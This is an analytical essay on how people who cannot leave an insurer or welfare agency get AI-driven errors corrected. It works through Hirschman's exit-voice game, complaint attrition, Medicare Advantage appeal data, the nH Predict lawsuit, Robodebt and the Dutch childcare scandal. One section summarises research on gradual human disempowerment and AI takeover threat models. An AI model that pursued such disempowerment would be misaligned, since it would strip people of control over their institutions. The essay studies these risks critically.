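Emotional attachment is the most doubtful reason to count someone as unable to leave. Most of the #Keep4o protesters could have managed with another assistant, however much they missed GPT-4o, so they were loyal in Hirschman's sense but not dependent. Someone whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot may be unable to do without it for a while. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects such bonds to form as AI enters care, upbringing and intimate life, but also expects some people to resist AI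 because it threatens their autonomy.

### Cases that test the definition

The definition of dependence is based on what a claimant would live on without the benefit. A parent who buys food with child benefit is therefore dependent, even though an agency could argue that every claimant is free to leave because nobody has to claim. Despite HMRC's monopoly, a well-paid parent who could decline the money and barely notice is not dependent.

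*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to organisations that delegate important work to AI. The test is whether they could reverse the arrangement in practice, and a nominal right to withdraw counts for little. A benefits agency that has dismissed its human assessors might be unable to switch off a faulty system without stopping everyone's payments, so it could agree with a complaint and still keep the system running. Fallback systems, experienced staff and tested procedures for changing over would reduce that risk.

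Suppose a face check wrongly locks a driver out of the app they work through, and a rival platform uses similar software that has a 60 per cent chance of making the same mistake. Leaving then gives the driver only a 40 per cent chance of keeping their income. A driver with savings can take that chance, but one whose rent is due may not be able to. Such a driver depends on a type of software rather than on one company, and each company can truthfully say that its drivers are free to work elsewhere.

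### The exit, voice and loyalty game

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models Hirschman's ideas as a game between a citizen and a government. The same structure fits a person and any organisation with power over them. Before the game starts, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. The citizen then leaves, stays silent or objects. (The paper calls silence "loyalty", meaning resignation rather than attachment.) Objecting lowers the citizen's payoff by c, and the government responds by either returning what it took or ignoring the objection. If the government ignores the objection, the citizen then leaves or stays.

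A citizen who leaves receives E, which can be negative, and one who stays and says nothing receives 0. Keeping the citizen is worth L to the government, on top of whatever it took. Both sides know all these values.

Suppose a subscriber has paid in advance for an AI company's plan. The company then withdraws a feature, which costs the subscriber $60 and saves the company $60. Moving to a rival would leave the subscriber $15 better off than staying without the feature. Complaining would take $5 worth of the subscriber's time. The company expects $150 in future profit if the subscriber stays.

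Now suppose a benefits agency has wrongly stopped a claimant's £1,000 payment. Abandoning the claim would also lose the claimant £500 of linked support, and complaining costs £40 in time and postage. Keeping the claimant on its books is worth £100 to the agency, perhaps because its budget grows with its caseload. Each cell of the table lists the person's payoff first and the organisation's second.

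| Outcome | General payoffs | Subscriber and company | Claimant and agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at once | E; 1 | $15; $60 | −£500; £1,000 |
| Stays silent | 0; 1 + L | $0; $210 | £0; £1,100 |
| Objects and gets the benefit back | 1 − c; L | $55; $150 | £960; £100 |
| Objects, is ignored and leaves | E − c; 1 | $10; $60 | −£540; £1,000 |
| Objects, is ignored and stays | −c; 1 + L | −$5; $210 | −£40; £1,100 |

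We can solve the game by starting with the last move. An ignored subscriber would leave, because leaving gains $10 and staying loses $5. The company therefore gets $60 if it ignores the complaint and $150 if it restores the feature, so it restores the feature. The subscriber can foresee this and complains. An ignored claimant would stay, because staying loses £40 and leaving loses £540. The agency therefore gets £1,100 if it ignores the complaint and £100 if it pays, so it ignores the complaint. The claimant can foresee this and doesn't complain.

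In general, the organisation responds only if E is above 0, so that the person could credibly leave, and L is above 1, so that the organisation would lose more from the departure than it gained from the harm. Valuing the claimant more highly would not be enough on its own. If the agency valued the claimant at £5,000, it would get £6,000 by ignoring the complaint and £5,000 by paying. An exit option alone would not be enough either. If a charity's grant made leaving worth £200 to the claimant, the agency would still ignore the complaint, because it had saved £1,000 and would lose only £100.

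Uncertainty about who would leave can help people who cannot. Suppose every subscriber who lost the feature complains, and the company cannot tell which of them would leave. As in the airline example, the company should restore the feature if enough of them would leave, in this case more than 40 per cent. Subscribers who cannot leave then get the feature back too. Uncertainty doesn't help people who claim from a benefits agency, because the agency knows they cannot get the benefit anywhere else.

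Clark and colleagues also let the government decide beforehand whether to take anything. A government that depends on its citizens then takes only from those who cannot leave, while one that does not depend on them takes from everybody. By the same logic, an organisation that wanted to save money with error-prone software would use it first on people with no alternative.

The main historical illustration is East Germany in 1989. Hungary opened its border with Austria in May, which gave East Germans their first realistic way out since 1961. Protests grew in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. The order of events fits the model, but Soviet support for the government was weakening in the same months, so we cannot tell from this case how much the new exit contributed.

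### What the game leaves out

A claimant can vote, appeal to a court or talk to a journalist. Clark and colleagues count voting against a government as exit, so their model partly covers elections. But they assume that people with a common grievance have already organised, and organising is usually the hardest part for scattered claimants. They also accept that voice can hurt a government, but in their model it does the same damage whether or not the government gives way, so it cannot affect the government's decision.

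A court can make ignoring a complaint more expensive than answering it. Suppose the agency saves £1,000 by ignoring a claimant but faces a 30 per cent chance of a judgment that would cost it £4,000. The expected cost of ignoring the claimant is £1,200, so the agency should pay, even though the claimant still cannot leave. Bad publicity can have the same effect, as can an official's sense of duty, if the official minds breaking the law more than exceeding the budget.

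People who cannot leave may also benefit when someone else can. Clark and colleagues argue that a foreign aid donor can obtain political reform if the receiving government needs the money and the donor wants the reform and can credibly threaten to withdraw. The studies they cite link aid to democratic reform after the Cold War but not during it, when donors did not want to lose allies. Even then, governments tended to make the smallest changes that would satisfy the donor. A ministry that funds a benefits agency could press it on behalf of claimants in the same way, but might get similarly superficial results.

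The game also assumes that the organisation caused the harm deliberately and profits from it. Hirschman was thinking of accidental lapses that managers would want to correct if they knew about them. AI faults can be either. If a program rejects valid forms and staff have to process them again by hand, the agency gains nothing, and one clear complaint may be enough to get the fault fixed. If the program wrongly stops payments, the agency saves money each time and has less reason to believe a complaint.

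Hirschman held that voice should matter most where leaving is impossible or very difficult, which is nearly the opposite of the game's result. Schoppa defends this view in *Taking Voice Seriously* with research on how people come to act together. People who cannot escape a harm have more to gain from ending it. A claimant who stands to recover £1,000 should spend £40 on a protest if joining raises its chance of success by more than 4 percentage points. If a private alternative would cover £900 of the loss, success is worth only another £100, so joining would have to raise the chance by more than 40 points.

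One person's protest can also change what others expect. Schoppa gives the example of a dictator considering a fivefold increase in the price of water. Everyone needs water and nobody can avoid the increase, so a few early protesters may convince the rest that enough people will join. Neighbours who have known one another for years are easier to mobilise, and such ties form where people seldom move away. A cautious government will retreat at the first signs of unrest, because it can judge from them how much people can bear.

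Schoppa therefore expects organisations to respond best when leaving is very easy or impossible, and worst in between, where some people leave and the rest do not organise. The article's curves illustrate this argument but are not based on data, and Schoppa calls for experiments to test it. Evidence on Hirschman's ideas has generally been hard to produce. The review *Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000) found the results up to then "somewhat disappointing" and attributed this to the hidden complexity of Hirschman's apparently simple scheme.

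The two views apply to different situations. The game describes an organisation that profits from the harm, knows that the people affected cannot leave and faces no added penalty for ignoring them. Blocked exit strengthens voice when many people suffer the same visible harm at once and can find one another, or when the organisation wants to know what went wrong. A sudden rise in the price of water fits the first of these cases better than a program that stops claimants' benefits individually, by letter. Prisoners in the same building may share their experiences more easily than claimants in different towns, but prison staff can punish those who organise.

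### When institutions need people less

The game takes L, the value of keeping a person, as given. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI will reduce the need for people across whole societies. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles.
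3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, including those that would rather not.
4. As institutions need people less, they will serve them less well, and votes and consumer choices will lose some of their force.
5. Economies, states and cultures will not reliably correct one another, because a failure in one can spread to the others.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over their societies, and perhaps the means to survive. This could happen even if no AI system seized power and each did what its owner asked. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the loss of influence could begin before AI works alone, if human-AI teams outcompete unaided people while producing work that departs from human values.

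The closest existing evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. A government that can sell oil needs taxpayers less and has less reason to give them a say. Clark and colleagues explain this as a fall in L, and argue that the share of revenue from oil matters more than the amount. They also point out that Norway and Canada remained democratic because their institutions were already strong when the money arrived. This is encouraging for today's democracies, but AI, unlike oil, might replace police officers, judges and tax officials. Kulveit and colleagues count their ability to refuse orders among the checks that would weaken.

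How well people are treated once their labour is no longer needed depends largely on how much of their good treatment now comes from being useful. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post about the paper, attributes most of society's alignment with people to their usefulness. Yet many states support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. Votes and the wishes of working relatives explain some of that support, but some probably comes from a sense of obligation that could outlast the need for labour.

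The informal notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reply that people would still own capital, could tax whatever AI systems earned and could ask truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble. The notes argue that, if AI is aligned, a few owners and officials are much more likely to gain extreme power than everyone is to lose power. But they accept that states would lose an incentive to look after ordinary citizens. For benefit claimants, that is the main problem, because rulers who need neither their work nor their taxes have little reason to answer them.

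Jedlička objects that the argument treats people as onlookers when they would fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Resistance could slow or redirect the process. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the argument is that this need will diminish. Jedlička also accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

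*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how leverage affects bargaining between people and AI over resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. If the AI cares nothing for people, exchange can leave both sides better off only if the AI would achieve less than three-quarters of its full output without human help. Once it needs no help, people can keep their former standard of living only if a breakdown in bargaining would reduce that output by more than a quarter. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. If AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it.

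The argument implies that more people would have the same options for exit and voice as benefit claimants have now. If wages disappeared and the state paid everyone an income from taxes on AI, each citizen would depend on a single payer that did not need their work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that these payments would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Threats to strike or emigrate would have little effect, and people would have to rely on votes, courts and other procedures that bind the state whether or not it needs their work.

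Such procedures are easier to obtain from institutions that still need the people demanding them. Clark and colleagues explain that citizens have little reason to trust a government's promise of good treatment if they expect it to need them less later. Rulers who wanted investment therefore sometimes accepted institutions that would limit their later power. By the same reasoning, workers and taxpayers have more power to demand enforceable rights against automated decisions now than they would after AI had replaced most of their work.

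## What silence does and does not show

An insurer or benefits agency that uses AI on people who cannot leave learns about the AI's mistakes mainly from complaints. Because people often say nothing after a system has harmed them, managers who receive few complaints cannot tell from that alone whether the system works, though they may conclude that it does.

### From harm to complaint

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat divided the path from an injury to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they recognise that something has harmed them. They blame when they hold somebody else responsible and think something could be done about it. They claim when they ask that person or organisation for a remedy. In one of the paper's examples, some people living downwind of a nuclear test site have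 cancer and don't know it, and others know they are ill but have never connected the illness with the tests. Neither group will complain. Felstiner and his co-authors thought most injuries drop out at these early stages, which leave hardly any records.

Claiming also takes effort. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), a book about citizens' dealings with the state, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide that effort into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs include finding out that a right to appeal exists and how to use it. Compliance costs include forms, documents and deadlines, and HMRC's 70 questions were a heavy example. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of having no control. People often face all of these while they are ill or short of money.

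The number of complaints is therefore the number of harms multiplied by the chance of completing each step, given that the person completed the one before. For example, if an insurer wrongly refuses treatment to 10,000 patients, the calculation starts with 10,000 and multiplies it by each of these chances in turn.

| Step | Share who get through | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Realise that the refusal harms them | 60% | 6,000 |
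| Blame the insurer, not their doctor or their own paperwork | 50% | 3,000 |
| Find out how to appeal | 70% | 2,100 |
| Complete the forms in time | 50% | 1,050 |
| Can face going ahead | 60% | 630 |

At each step, at least half of the remaining patients continue, yet the insurer receives only 630 appeals, about one for every sixteen wrongful refusals. Appeals can also fall while wrongful refusals rise. If wrongful refusals doubled to 20,000 while a longer form cut the share of patients who finish it from 50 to 20 per cent, appeals would fall by a fifth, to 504. A manager who watched only appeals would mistake this for an improvement.

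Silence can still be good evidence that there is no fault when harmed people are likely to complain. Suppose an agency suspects a fault that, if it exists, has harmed 1,000 people. If 6.3 per cent of them would complain, as in the table, the agency should expect 63 complaints, and hearing nothing would almost rule out the fault. If only one in a thousand would complain, and they decide independently, the chance of hearing nothing is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent. The agency needs to know the complaint rate to interpret silence, and it can't work out that rate from complaints alone.

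### Who complains less

To measure who stays silent, a researcher needs a list of victims compiled independently of complaints. The economist Devesh Raval found such lists in consumer protection cases, where the authorities had records of the people a company had harmed. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), he compared where victims lived with where complaints came from. Relative to the number of victims, heavily Black and Hispanic communities produced fewer complaints. The comparison is between areas, so it can't show which residents stayed silent or why.

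Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg (2024) later found a similar pattern in city services. How quickly residents of New York and Chicago reported problems such as fallen trees varied widely between neighbourhoods, along social and economic lines. A fallen tree is much easier to notice than a wrong decision by an algorithm, so differences in naming could be larger for AI systems, though neither study tested this.

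Small disadvantages at each step compound. If members of one group are a fifth less likely than others to get through each of the five steps in the table, they will file about a third as many appeals (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) for the same number of harms. An organisation that fixes the faults with the most complaints first would then fix that group's faults last.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage shows how much a real set of appeals can reveal. Under this programme, private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health cover mainly for people over 65, to about 33 million members. Nearly all of them need the insurer's approval before certain treatments, which is called prior authorisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the figures that insurers must report to the government. (KFF is a health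 policy research organisation.)

Insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, in full or in part. Of these denials, 11.5 per cent were appealed, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals overturned the denial at least partially. The figures do not separate out denials that involved AI, so they are evidence about how people respond to refusals in general.

The percentages imply about 471,500 appeals and 380,500 reversals, so about 9.3 per cent of all denials were reversed. Another 2.2 per cent were upheld on appeal, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5 per cent, about 3.6 million decisions. If everyone appealed, the number of reversals would depend almost entirely on that last group.

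| Assumed overturn rate for unappealed denials | Denials that would be reversed | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380,500 | 9.3% |
| 10% | 743,000 | 18.1% |
| 40% | 1.83 million | 44.7% |
| 80.7%, as for appealed denials | 3.31 million | 80.7% |
| 100% | 4.01 million | 97.8% |

From these data alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9 to 98 per cent, because nobody appealed 3.6 million of them. An insurer that counted every unappealed denial as correct would put its accuracy at 90.7 per cent. A critic who applied the overturn rate on appeal to all denials would say that 80.7 per cent were wrong. Both estimates use the same data but make different assumptions about the unappealed denials.

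Selection is the most likely reason to expect a lower rate among unappealed denials. Patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when their case is strong, so the appeals that insurers see may be the strongest cases. But selection can also raise the rate among unappealed denials, because the patients who most need treatment may be too ill to appeal.

The trend since 2019 suggests that many winnable cases still go unappealed. The appeal rate rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. If appellants had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped noticeably, but it stayed above 80 per cent every year. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of treatments and the rules for insurers changed over the same period.

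Appeals in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, show how hard such patterns are to interpret. In 2022, people appealed 19.6 per cent of denied requests for ambulance transport and won 26.3 per cent of those appeals. For medical equipment such as wheelchairs, they appealed only 1.5 per cent of denials but won 63.9 per cent of the appeals. These figures can't show whether only people with excellent cases appealed over equipment or whether thousands of others would also have won.

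A low appeal rate also does not by itself show that an insurer decides claims well. Members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan appealed 1.6 per cent of denials, the lowest rate among the large insurers, and won 51 per cent of those appeals, also the lowest. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and reviewers may disagree less. But because so few denials were appealed, the share of all its denials that would be reversed on appeal could be anything from 0.8 to 99.2 per cent, a wider range than for the industry as a whole.

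An insurer that reverses a decision may still have decided reasonably on the file it first had. KFF cautions that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In that case the remedy might be a clearer form, though the patient still had to wait for treatment.

A random sample would settle much of this. Suppose Medicare drew 400 of the 4.1 million denials at random, and physicians reviewed each with the full medical record, without knowing whether the patient had appealed. If they would reverse half of them, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

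1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or about five points either way, and it would be smaller for any other share. At $500 a review, $200,000 would narrow a range of 88 points to one of 10. The reviewers could record missing paperwork separately from bad judgment. They would sometimes disagree with one another, which the margin doesn't cover, and comparing insurers, or AI-assisted denials with others, would take a separate sample of similar size for each. Audit programmes for some public benefits already review random samples of decisions.

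Even a perfect sample of denials would miss treatment that nobody requested. A doctor who expects a refusal may not ask, and a patient who has already fought one denial may not want to fight another.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Silence after a denial is central to *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit that families of two deceased patients filed in November 2023. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after a hospital stay, such as time in a skilled nursing facility. The parties disagree about what UnitedHealth does with the estimate.

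The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors' judgment to decide when to stop paying for nursing care. It also alleges that the company told staff to keep nursing stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who did not. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. The complaint says that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing care in July 2022, after two and a half weeks of physical therapy, although his therapist's notes described paralysis and weakness. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

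UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (UnitedHealth Group, 2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that helps staff prepare for a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care, but only naviHealth's physicians, who number about 122, can deny it. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

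The company accepts that coordinators use the program to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs to stay. The program could therefore affect denials without deciding any of them, since a short predicted stay might lead to an earlier review and so an earlier chance to deny. The company's description doesn't show whether this happened.

The lawsuit's best-known figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. They base this on the claim that over 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, which they make "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the claim and suggests that the figure refers to data for the whole market. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures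 how often appealed denials are overturned, not how often nH Predict is wrong.

The plaintiffs take the other figure, an appeal rate of about 0.2 per cent, from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*. That study covers insurance bought through HealthCare.gov, not Medicare Advantage, where the appeal rate for prior authorisation in 2024 was more than fifty times higher. Neither rate measures how often nursing patients appeal when an insurer ends their cover in the middle of a stay. Those appeals go to an outside reviewer, while KFF's Medicare Advantage figures count appeals to the insurers.

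Together, the two figures would also undermine the claimed error rate. If patients appealed 0.2 per cent of denials and won 90 per cent of those appeals, 0.18 per cent of all denials would be reversed. If every denial were appealed, the share reversed could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

The patients' own stories are still allegations, but they are better evidence of how people fall silent. Glennette Kell, who could not walk after leg surgery, appealed when UnitedHealth stopped covering her nursing care in September 2023. The outside reviewer ruled for her, but a second denial letter had arrived the day before. She lost her next appeal and paid about $10,000 herself. When her doctor referred her to a nursing facility again in November, she expected another refusal and went home. Her decision produced no denial or appeal, so it would not appear in any of KFF's figures.

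Some of the patients who succeeded had expert help. A hospital case worker appealed for Darlene Buckner, who had just had heart surgery, and won the next day. The insurer agreed to cover Frank Perry's rehabilitation after his wife called to dispute a denial. She is a physician, and most patients don't have one at home to call for them.

### What a wrong denial saves

The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth kept using a faulty program because it knew that few patients would appeal. Whether or not this is true of UnitedHealth, the incentive is easy to calculate. Let V be the cost of the treatment, a the appeal rate and r the overturn rate. If the insurer pays only when it loses an appeal, a wrong denial saves it on average

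V × (1 − a × r)

At the 2024 rates for Medicare Advantage, an insurer that denies a $10,000 treatment saves about $9,070 on average, less the cost of handling appeals. Losing four appeals in five hardly reduces the saving, because so few denials are appealed. A regulator would have to fine the insurer about $98,000 for each reversal, nearly ten times the cost of the treatment, to remove the gain. If only 0.2 per cent of denials are appealed and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed, as the plaintiffs claim, the fine would have to be about $5.5 million.

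This calculation applies average rates to wrong denials, which patients may appeal more often than correct ones. It also leaves out what happens to the patient after a denial. A Medicare Advantage insurer normally pays for hospital care too. If refusing rehabilitation raises the chance of a $30,000 hospital stay by 30 percentage points, the expected added cost is $9,000, which almost wipes out the saving. The complaint describes several patients who went back to hospital after a denial. An insurer that looked only at its nursing care budget would miss these hospital costs.

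An incentive to deny care is also not evidence that anyone acted on it. UnitedHealth points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control spending and that regulators expect insurers to refuse unnecessary care. But an honest insurer would have the same misleading information, because its records would show lower spending and few appeals whether the program had cut waste or cut treatment that patients needed.

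### What the court has decided

Patients must normally finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had. Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025). The plaintiffs had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to the final level, so that no case could ever finish. If that were true, further appeals would be futile. A judge has to treat plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage, so Tunheim did not find that UnitedHealth had done either thing.

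Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith implied in contracts. Both rest on a statement in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The remaining dispute is therefore about who or what made the decisions, and it could be resolved without determining whether any denial was medically wrong.

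The next major ruling, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, was about evidence. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and what it was meant to achieve, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how the company evaluated and paid the staff involved. She also ordered it to produce its internal AI review board's records. The company must also identify the staff involved in denying cover to 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

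Elkins refused the plaintiffs' requests for the program's source code, data and rules, and for general financial information about the company. She deferred the question of whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The documents may show what managers wanted from the program and how they treated staff who departed from its predictions. Without the code and data, the plaintiffs will find it harder to test those predictions.

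Elkins cited a 2024 Senate investigation to explain why older records mattered. Senate staff found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than the 90 per cent figure because it does not depend on who appealed. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and procedures at the same time as its software, so the increase cannot show how much the software contributed. It also cannot show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

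By the autumn of 2026, no court had ruled on the central allegations or certified the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. In August the two sides were arguing over the plaintiffs' theory that members had overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had raised this defence far too late, but on 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add it.

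In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have slipped, because the September ruling gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and required the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines. Carol Clemens, Frank Perry and William Hull were alive when they joined the amended complaint as plaintiffs in April 2024, but by September 2026 representatives of their estates had replaced them.

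## Four welfare systems and how their errors came to light

A court may not decide for years how UnitedHealth used nH Predict, but courts and official inquiries have already established most of the facts about four welfare systems: Robodebt in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands, MiDAS in Michigan and home-care allocation in Arkansas. In all four, claimants could not take their claims to a rival, so correction depended on someone hearing their objections and acting on them.

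### Robodebt in Australia

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

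The error came from a calculation called income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the scheme divided the tax office's figure for their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported, the department asked them to explain the difference. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

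Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. In this simplified example, the full benefit is $550 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. The person reports everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
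| Benefit received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $125 | $125 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,525, although the person owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but people who claim benefits for part of a year seldom have one. They needed records of their earnings each fortnight to disprove the debt, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year.

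In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments and had proposed the scheme, went ahead with it anyway. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme.

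Some claimants appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the later Royal Commission identified 431 cases, starting in 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate. In another 114 cases the tribunal accepted averaging, but the Royal Commissioner found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that the method itself was unlawful. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* dates the first of his five decisions to 8 March 2017.

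The Department of Human Services neither appealed these decisions nor stopped averaging. It had to accept the result for the person who had won, but it felt free to reject the reasoning for everyone else. The tribunal's first tier held private hearings and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have taken the dispute to a tier that published its decisions, so by not appealing, the department kept other claimants from learning that they had a winning argument.

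The department also saw few cases for the size of the scheme, about one decision for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. Yet the tribunal had rejected the averaged figure in 79 per cent of the 545 decisions, and Carney's reasons applied to anyone whose debt was based only on averaging. One of Carney's five decisions was enough to explain the fault to the department without more complaints.

By the end of 2016 the press was criticising the scheme too, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry and concluded in April that the scheme was operating lawfully, after which it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the Royal Commission, she did not mention the 2014 legal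 advice at a meeting in January, and when the Ombudsman later received the advice, it came with a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. The investigation therefore did more harm than having none, because it gave the government an independent endorsement to cite.

Carney lost his seat on the tribunal that September after almost forty years. The Royal Commissioner found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Losing the seat left Carney free to criticise the scheme in public. Carney's 2018 article, together with another tribunal decision, led the Department of Social Services to seek advice from an outside law firm. In a draft of August 2018, the firm advised that the method was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

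Lawsuits finally stopped the scheme. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the department reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method. Legal Aid then brought another for Deanna Amato. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government agreed to court orders in Amato's favour and stopped raising debts from averaging alone. Because the government had consented to the orders, no judge had ruled on whether the whole scheme was lawful (BTW Media, 2026).

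Compensation took much longer. A class action that began in the same month ended in 2021 with a settlement of $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain members of the group. The claimants' lawyers had not seen much of the evidence about what officials knew. The Royal Commission, which sat from August 2022 to July 2023, published thousands of documents, and two members of the group used them to seek a new hearing, alleging misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. Justice Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026, calling the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

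The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, equal to only 29 per cent of the people with unlawful debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register, because the 2021 settlement had not required it. After a $35 million commission for the company that funded the appeal, the settlement leaves an average of roughly $3,500 per claimant. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the promised savings.

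### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Averaging by itself caused most of the harm in Robodebt. In the Netherlands, an algorithm helped choose whom to investigate, but officials and judges decided what happened next. The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. After a much-publicised fraud in 2013, it began to pursue parents much more aggressively.

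From that year it also used a risk classification model, which learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that reviewers received no information about why a score was high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

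A high score led to questions but did not by itself create a debt. The all-or-nothing rule made the debts ruinous, because a parent who could not prove paying the full personal contribution to childcare costs lost the benefit for the entire year. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers €9,000 and the parent must pay the other €1,000. If the parent can document only €900, a proportionate rule might reclaim a tenth of the benefit, or €900, while the all-or-nothing rule reclaims all €9,000. Officials could also refuse a payment plan if they judged that the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

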